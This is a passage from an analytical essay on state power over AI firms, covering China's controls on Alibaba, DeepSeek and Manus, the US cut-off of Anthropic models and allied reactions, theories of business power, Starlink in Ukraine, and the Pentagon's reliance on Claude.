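The economic damage from the crackdown is harder to measure. Alibaba's shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, but in the same period China had long Covid lockdowns, interest rates rose, and American regulators threatened to delist Chinese companies from US exchanges. The government's own behaviour is better evidence that the damage was large. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* reported that by January 2023 the government was easing the campaign to revive the economy, and Didi was about to return to the app stores. Datenna (2024), a data company, notes that a senior financial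 official announced the end of the crackdown at about that time.

The same month, however, records showed government entities taking golden shares in units of Alibaba and Tencent. Officials had found that sudden punishment frightened investors, so they replaced some of it with this quieter, more permanent form of influence.

### Travel, foreign sales and the army

Chinese officials now treat AI researchers as something to protect. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad. State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but such limits are unusual for private firms, according to the Straits Times' version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank.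 In September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes how many people the limits cover.

There is firmer evidence for a narrower power to stop people leaving the country. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026 let officials block citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This covers suspected leaks, but does not by itself require engineers who have done nothing wrong to get permission before travelling abroad.

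The clearest case of a blocked sale is Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, but Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. The Financial Times reported that the authorities also barred two of the founders from leaving China during their investigation. In July the government published rules that tightened its control over companies' investments abroad, according to TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026). China's export rules also limit the transfer of ByteDance's algorithms.

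The evidence for military links is much weaker. An American official told reporters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. Later that year, a White House memo reportedly accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba denied. The US government published no evidence for either accusation. DeepSeek's models have appeared in Chinese army tenders, but anyone can download them, so the army could use them without the firm's help. Chinese military researchers have also used Meta's open-weight Llama, which is not generally seen as evidence that Meta works for Beijing.

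The Cairo Review goes further, claiming there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI firms are deeply involved in China's military industry. It cites no source, and outsiders would probably not know about a secret contract. The public record supports only the claim that American AI firms' military work is far better documented than Chinese firms'.

### Steering or control?

Schneier's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* calls China's chosen AI giants "ostensibly private but widely understood to be an extension of the state". The Cairo Review describes the arrangement as "steering before seizure", arguing that Beijing has enough tools to make a firm serve national goals without owning it. It adds that ownership would do harm, because a nationalized firm might lose its best researchers and work more slowly. It also notes that Chinese policy documents express considerable concern about attracting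 talent and supporting private companies.

Ownership records suggest that China's leading AI developers are more like private businesses than arms of the state. WireScreen (2026), which traces Chinese shareholdings, found that founders control three of them. Founders hold 81.6% of DeepSeek and 51.8% of Moonshot AI's main Beijing company, while MiniMax's founder has under a quarter of the shares but most of the votes. WireScreen also traced 18.1% of the Moonshot company to 18 government bodies through several layers of other investors, a substantial holding but too small to outvote the founder. Tencent has invested in all five of the best-known AI start-ups while building models that compete with theirs, which looks like an ordinary commercial market.

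Shares are a poor guide to control, though, as the campaign against Alibaba showed. The six decision rights are a better test:

| Decision | What officials control | What the firm mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| What it trains | State compute, some chip purchases, subjects the model must refuse | The model's size, design and purpose |
| Who may use the model | Transfers abroad of some technology | Its customers, and whether to publish the weights |
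| For which purposes | Political uses | Commercial uses |
| When it is released | Public services in mainland China | Internal use and research |
| Whom it hires | Foreign travel by leading staff | Recruitment and pay |
| Who profits | Sales of the company to foreigners | Dividends and new investors |

The table shows a strong state veto alongside considerable commercial freedom, and two incidents suggest that the freedom is real. Manus moved abroad and agreed to a sale before Beijing stepped in to stop it. In September 2026, according to a report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If the report is accurate, officials did not know what two of the country's leading AI firms were doing with their users' data.

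Chinese AI firms are therefore not "state-controlled in all but name" in their day-to-day work, though the phrase is closer to the truth about what would happen if a firm openly defied the leadership. No Chinese firm is known to have refused a military request as Anthropic did, but that could mean the firms always agree, are afraid to refuse in public, or have not been asked for anything they object to.

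The Cairo Review's theory has a weakness of its own, which is that it is hard to prove wrong. Almost anything short of taking the shares counts as steering. The essay does list conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- An indispensable firm resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or sanctions threaten China's access to chips and models.
- An American firm makes a dangerous breakthrough while China depends on private firms with other priorities.
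- Chinese firms come to rely on computing clusters abroad, foreign cloud services or foreign capital in ways the government cannot accept.

The last of these has partly happened. Chinese developers have been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing has not seized the firms, which mildly supports the theory. But Beijing does seize private companies when it thinks it must. In 2018 it took over Anbang, a heavily indebted insurer that had been buying hotels and other businesses around the world, and later moved much of the business to a state-owned successor. Anbang was a financial risk and had no researchers for the state to lose, so it is a poor model for DeepSeek, but the takeover does show that private ownership in China lasts only as long as the leadership finds it useful.

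### What the June order did to everyone else

On 12 June 2026, Washington's order cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing governments without a leading AI firm how dependent they were. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collected European politicians' responses. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said that British companies and hospitals had been trying out the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted his access to Fable 5 restored. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

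The order came weeks after Anthropic admitted India to its programme for finding and repairing software flaws, and about a week after Tata Consultancy Services announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes an official who said that India would raise the matter through diplomats. It also quotes a security executive who said that Indian companies, including banks, would have to go back to older tools and manual checks, and would need weeks instead of hours to repair flaws. He sells security services, so he had some reason to stress the danger.

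Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, thought the cut-off was the inevitable result of technology that shapes war. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues instead that Washington was dealing with a domestic security worry and hardly thought about its allies. The outcome fits Leicht's account better. Washington lifted the order once Anthropic had satisfied American officials, and there is no sign that a foreign government's protest made any difference.

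Researchers quoted by The Decoder agree about the danger but not the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants Europe to pool its money, as it did to build Airbus aircraft. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build anything like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and he thinks the French firm Mistral has fallen far behind.

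Leicht also prefers bargaining where it works. But he thinks that if frontier models prove decisive and Washington stays this unpredictable, a country has to build its own frontier model whatever the cost, and that half-measures would be "sovereignty theatre". Washington seems more likely to stay unpredictable than frontier models are to prove decisive.

Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper way for governments to protect their access to AI. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 briefly led one ranking of such models in April 2026. A government that runs a copy on its own computers is safe from a sudden cut-off by Washington or Beijing. But it has to accept a model some months behind the frontier, and whatever the developer trained that model not to say. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen adds that nobody should count on commercial firms to keep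 publishing their models' weights.

### Europe, Britain, the Gulf and India

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of these governments. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including models from firms based outside the EU. It can demand documents, test models, and order a firm to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a firm up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to the most capable models. The law presumes a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

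The Commission can use these powers to keep a foreign model out of Europe, but not to make a firm supply one. Using them harshly could even lead a firm to delay its European launch. The EU is therefore also putting public money into large computing centres, which it calls AI factories and gigafactories. Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that governments should spend scarce funds on such a profitable industry. It recommends that they instead speed up permits and electricity grid connections, and build a coalition of democracies that supplies AI together.

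Britain has relied more on expertise and good relations. AISI tests American firms' models before release, and the government has signed cooperation agreements with several of the firms. It also classes data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Kalash notes. Britain still received no exemption in June, although AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only weeks before. DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014. The law that lets ministers block foreign purchases of sensitive AI companies came into force only in 2022.

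The Gulf states have money and energy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Abu Dhabi is also building a very large data centre campus that OpenAI will use. Small shareholdings bring a share of the profits, but they did not exempt the investing countries' citizens from the June order. The data centres give the Gulf states more bargaining power, because American firms need the capacity. But the data centres depend on American chips, and The Cairo Review's 2025 essay describes strong opposition in Congress to selling large numbers of those chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for fear that Chinese companies would get access to them.

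India is trying to grow its own developers. The IndiaAI Mission, a public programme, began in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion and rents subsidised chips to start-ups and universities. One start-up, Sarvam AI, got access to about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model for Indian languages. The government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return, according to reports that Kalash cites. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that a state that pays for a firm's computing could claim part of the firm's future value. By June 2026 the programme had helped launch four foundation models, and officials wanted a much larger budget for its second phase. The sums are still small compared with what the American firms spend. India is more likely to get useful models for its own languages and public services than a replacement for Mythos.

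### How rivals push each other

The Cairo Review argues that the American and Chinese governments are driving each other towards tighter control of AI, though each can sincerely regard its own measures as defensive. When the Pentagon punishes Anthropic, or Anthropic's engineers work inside the NSA, Chinese analysts conclude that American AI firms are part of the US security establishment. That gives Beijing more reason to guard its researchers and direct its own firms. American analysts see China's travel limits and party committees, conclude that Chinese firms are part of the state, and ask Washington to restrict chips and keep American firms closer to the government.

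The 2025 essay describes how this could get worse. If each government believed that the race depended on one or two firms, it might give those firms most of the compute. The firms would then become obvious targets for the other side's sanctions or sabotage, and would need even more state protection.

There is good evidence for part of this. American chip controls have strengthened China's desire to make its own chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* also identifies this incentive. Chinese companies now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by The Decoder. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were meant to stop technology leaking, and in September they named the United States as the destination officials feared. Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive companies after Meta tried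 to buy Manus.

All of these are reactions to something a rival did or might take. They do not show that either government tightened control over its own firms *because* it saw the other's firms as part of an army. The Cairo Review reports what Chinese analysts think but cites no official decision based on those views. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits were not necessarily connected with Manus. Many of the controls also have domestic causes. China introduced party organisations and golden shares to control companies and the media at home, and Washington issued the June order over a reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

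AI firms have also encouraged the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the industry uses such talk to resist regulation. If so, rivalry with China does not always tighten state control of American firms. It has helped to justify export limits and secret government work, but it has also given firms an argument against binding safety rules at home.

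## What lets an AI firm hold out against a government?

Anthropic defied the Pentagon in February 2026, lost its military work, and nine months later completed the largest stock market listing on record. The courts helped, but a firm can benefit from a ruling only if it has enough money and customers to last until then.

### Power a firm uses and power it has

Political scientists distinguish between instrumental power and structural power. Instrumental power comes from a firm's deliberate efforts to influence officials, such as lobbying, funding campaigns, suing or refusing a contract. Structural power comes from the state's need for what the firm provides, and a firm can have it without trying to influence anyone. Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Market economies leave most investment and hiring to private businesses, and voters punish politicians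 when jobs disappear. Politicians therefore worry about what businesses will do even when no one lobbies them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business.

Businesses still lose many political fights, so their structural power must vary. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that it depends on how easily a company can move its investment elsewhere. American employers had more influence over welfare policy when individual states made it, because each state feared losing employers to its neighbours, and less after the federal government stepped in during the 1930s. Pepper Culpepper adds in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that lobbying works best on subjects voters ignore.

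Neither condition favours AI firms. Their data centres cannot move, and after the June export order on Fable 5, a firm could expect Washington to try to stop it from taking its models abroad. Voters have also started paying attention to AI.

### Do technology firms rival states?

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the biggest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over the digital world they have built. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

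Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, disagreed in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Companies keep their staff and equipment on the territory of states, which can tax them, regulate them and use force. China's campaign against Alibaba was already showing how quickly a state could subdue a technology company. Bremmer's own example, Facebook's suspension of Trump, also looks weaker now. Trump was about to leave office at the time, and after he won the presidency again, Facebook's parent, Meta, paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer was more concerned about technology executives joining forces with the state than becoming independent of it.

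### Starlink in Ukraine

The best evidence for Bremmer's claim comes from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when a cyberattack disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces used. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister asked Elon Musk for help on Twitter, and within hours Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service over the country. SpaceX donated some of the terminals, and the American and Polish governments, among others, paid for many more. Ukrainian soldiers came to depend on them to direct artillery and fly drones, although the Pentagon had no contract specifying where the service would work.

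In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. Starlink coverage near Crimea was already off, and Elon Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn coverage off during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that US sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing service there without the government's approval. He also said that he would have obeyed an order from the president but never received one. Musk was therefore able to make the decision himself only because the US government had not made it.

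Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had gone further later that month, ordering engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled. The report relied on unnamed sources, and SpaceX called it inaccurate. But SpaceX has acknowledged another limit. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones because it had never intended the service to be a weapon.

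The Pentagon responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023. According to *The New York Times*, the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. This gave the Pentagon the power that Musk had exercised over Crimea, but only for those terminals. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a separate service for governments, and the US Space Force signed a contract for it that September.

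Building an alternative to SpaceX has been harder. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is launching its own network of communications satellites, but it has been planning the network since 2019, so the project was not a response to Musk. The Space Force approved about 20 companies to sell it satellite services, but SpaceX received most of the early orders. A newer military network, MILNET, will use hundreds of satellites built by SpaceX.

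In June 2025 Trump quarrelled with Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that they could not end most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. This is a clear example of structural power. No other company could do the job, so Musk benefited without having to persuade officials.

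### How badly did the Pentagon need Claude?

The Pentagon also depended on Claude, the first AI model approved for its classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The US command in the region used Claude during the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic answered questions about this from The National (2026).

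Claude was hard to replace because people had built other tools around it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, contained workflows written with Claude. A contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* describes a Pentagon memo that allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative" but prioritised removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence.

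Even so, the Pentagon managed without Anthropic in the end. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work would soon follow. A spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. If so, the Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline by more than a month.

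Anthropic's usefulness slowed its removal but did not get it a contract on its own terms. The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute. It could change AI suppliers within a year, whereas replacing SpaceX would take a rival with rockets and thousands of satellites.

Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking skills, strengthened the company's position for a time. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency was using the model, even though the NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. Reuters could not verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the report some support in May when he called Mythos a "separate national security moment" because it could find and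 repair software flaws. Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for "war activities" or supply chain work, which left room for other uses. Freedom Bunker (2026), relaying CNBC interviews, quotes both remarks.

These reports suggest that officials will make exceptions for a model without an equal, but OpenAI soon had a model with similar skills. Being indispensable is also risky for the firm. The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the developments that could push Washington towards closer control, because a state that relies on a model for targeting or cyber operations will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the model's maker.

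### Staff who can refuse

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. The contract was small, so Google lost little revenue by letting it end, and it had reason to keep its employees happy because it was competing for a limited supply of AI researchers.

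The protest changed Google's policy but did not end the programme. Palantir became a central supplier, and by 2026 its Maven platform was using Claude to help identify possible targets. Google's managers also became less willing to give in. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a cloud contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, and its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in protest. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company out of classified military work, also without success. OpenAI did add a clause on domestic surveillance to its contract, but it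 also faced outside criticism, so employee pressure was only part of the reason.

Employees would have more influence if enough of those who are hardest to replace were ready to leave. Anthropic had only about 5,300 staff in September, or one for every $6.6 million of annual revenue, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi about the company's investor prospectus, so each departure could hurt. But researchers who resign over a military contract take their skills to a competitor, and if that competitor also works for the military, the government loses nothing. And the threat of a walkout helps a firm resist the government only when employees and executives want the same thing, as they did at Anthropic.

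### Investors, customers and campaign money

Anthropic could afford to lose its government contracts, which bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. SpaceX, by contrast, told investors that its relationships with American agencies were critical. Anthropic therefore has less to lose than SpaceX, but also less leverage over officials.

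Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi. In November it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above the range it had first suggested. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of that revenue.

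New shareholders cannot easily force the company to compromise with the Pentagon, because a single special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells. Directors still have to consider the share price.

The listing also gives more people a reason to object if officials damage the company. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* cites an estimate that index funds, which many people hold in their pensions, will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The day after the listing, while Anthropic's shares were falling, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, complained about the timing. His complaint suggests that attacking a listed company is politically risky even among the president's allies, though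 it gives Anthropic little protection.

Money from investors can also create new dependence. Anthropic's June reserves, even if unspent, and its November proceeds would together cover only about a quarter of its nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. To pay for the rest, it has to keep its customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. A government could do Anthropic more harm by frightening those two companies than by cancelling its own orders.

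A little over a third of Anthropic's sales that year came from outside the United States. Foreign sales help a firm withstand losing the US government as a customer. They protect it much less against hostile regulation, because the government can cut off foreign customers, as the June order showed.

Campaign money has a mixed record of protecting AI firms from government pressure. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Two weeks later, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The donation did not protect the company from him and may have annoyed his allies. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump, but nobody has shown that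 this won OpenAI its Pentagon contract.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision, backed by much of the industry, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. By then, governors, parents' groups and child safety campaigners were following the issue. The vote fits Culpepper's argument that business lobbying is much less effective when an issue becomes prominent.

### What the firms need from the state

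The Cairo Review points out that AI firms need government help with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets. Much of this help is easy to delay without giving a reason:

- **Electricity and permits:** In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to help the industry add 50 gigawatts of power by 2027 and to speed up construction permits, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. State and local officials also have a say, and local opposition to data centres is growing.
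- **Chips:** Efforts to make leading AI chips outside Taiwan are at an early stage, so the firms depend on Washington's trade policy and on its ability to deter a Chinese attack.
- **Export permission:** Firms need to serve foreign customers and let foreign engineers work on their models. They also want officials to deny chips to their Chinese competitors, as Anthropic did in its 2025 proposals.
- **Protection from spies:** RAND's study of model weights concluded that a firm would probably need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable foreign governments.
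- **Visas:** Anthropic's prospectus warns that officials who dislike its views could respond with unfavourable visa decisions, investigations or selective enforcement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

Government contracts matter to AI firms less for the income than for the customers and influence they may bring later. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered federal agencies their models almost free, with Anthropic charging $1 for a year. A firm that nearly gives its product away to get into government is not yet exploiting the government's dependence, though it may hope to.

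The state's own interests limit these threats. Officials who block a data centre also lose the investment and weaken American AI relative to China's. Punishing one firm while helping its competitors is safer for them, as long as the competitors can take over its work.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Competition among AI firms gives a government less reason to coerce any one of them, but it also makes each firm expendable. When a firm refuses a government's demands, its rivals get a chance to win the business.

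Suppose four firms could do a job for the military, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If one refuses, the chance that the other three also refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so officials will find a willing supplier about two times out of three. In practice, the odds also depend on what happens to the first firm, because punishing it may frighten the others into agreeing. The February letter was meant to prevent that.

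A firm that refuses alone can achieve little, as an older case shows. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that, after the September 2001 attacks, the regional telephone company Qwest had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. The refusal protected Qwest's customers, but the NSA went ahead with the programme using records from larger companies. Anthropic's refusal similarly kept its model out of two uses but did not stop the Pentagon from seeking them elsewhere.

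Companies have more influence when they act together. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook all backed Apple in court in 2016 when it refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Their support made it harder to present Apple as one stubborn company. In March 2026, Microsoft and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But supporting a competitor's lawsuit costs a company far less than turning down the contract that the competitor lost.

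An agreement to turn down contracts might also be illegal. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott had broken antitrust law, although it was aimed at a government. The Court had earlier protected a boycott of white-owned shops by civil rights campaigners in Mississippi, who wanted equal treatment rather than higher pay. AI firms that jointly refused to allow mass surveillance would say their case was more like the Mississippi boycott. Officials could answer that the firms were competitors fixing their terms of sale. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating the industry, could use that argument to bring a case.

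The firms can avoid much of this risk by asking Congress to write the limits into law, since antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together. A law would also bind the firm most tempted to abandon the limits. Anthropic takes a similar approach to its proposal to slow AI development. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

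If the firms refused together, the government would have no comparable American model, at least until it could adapt an open-weight one. That would give the firms far more bargaining power than Anthropic had in February. It would also give officials a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act, because they could no longer turn to OpenAI instead.
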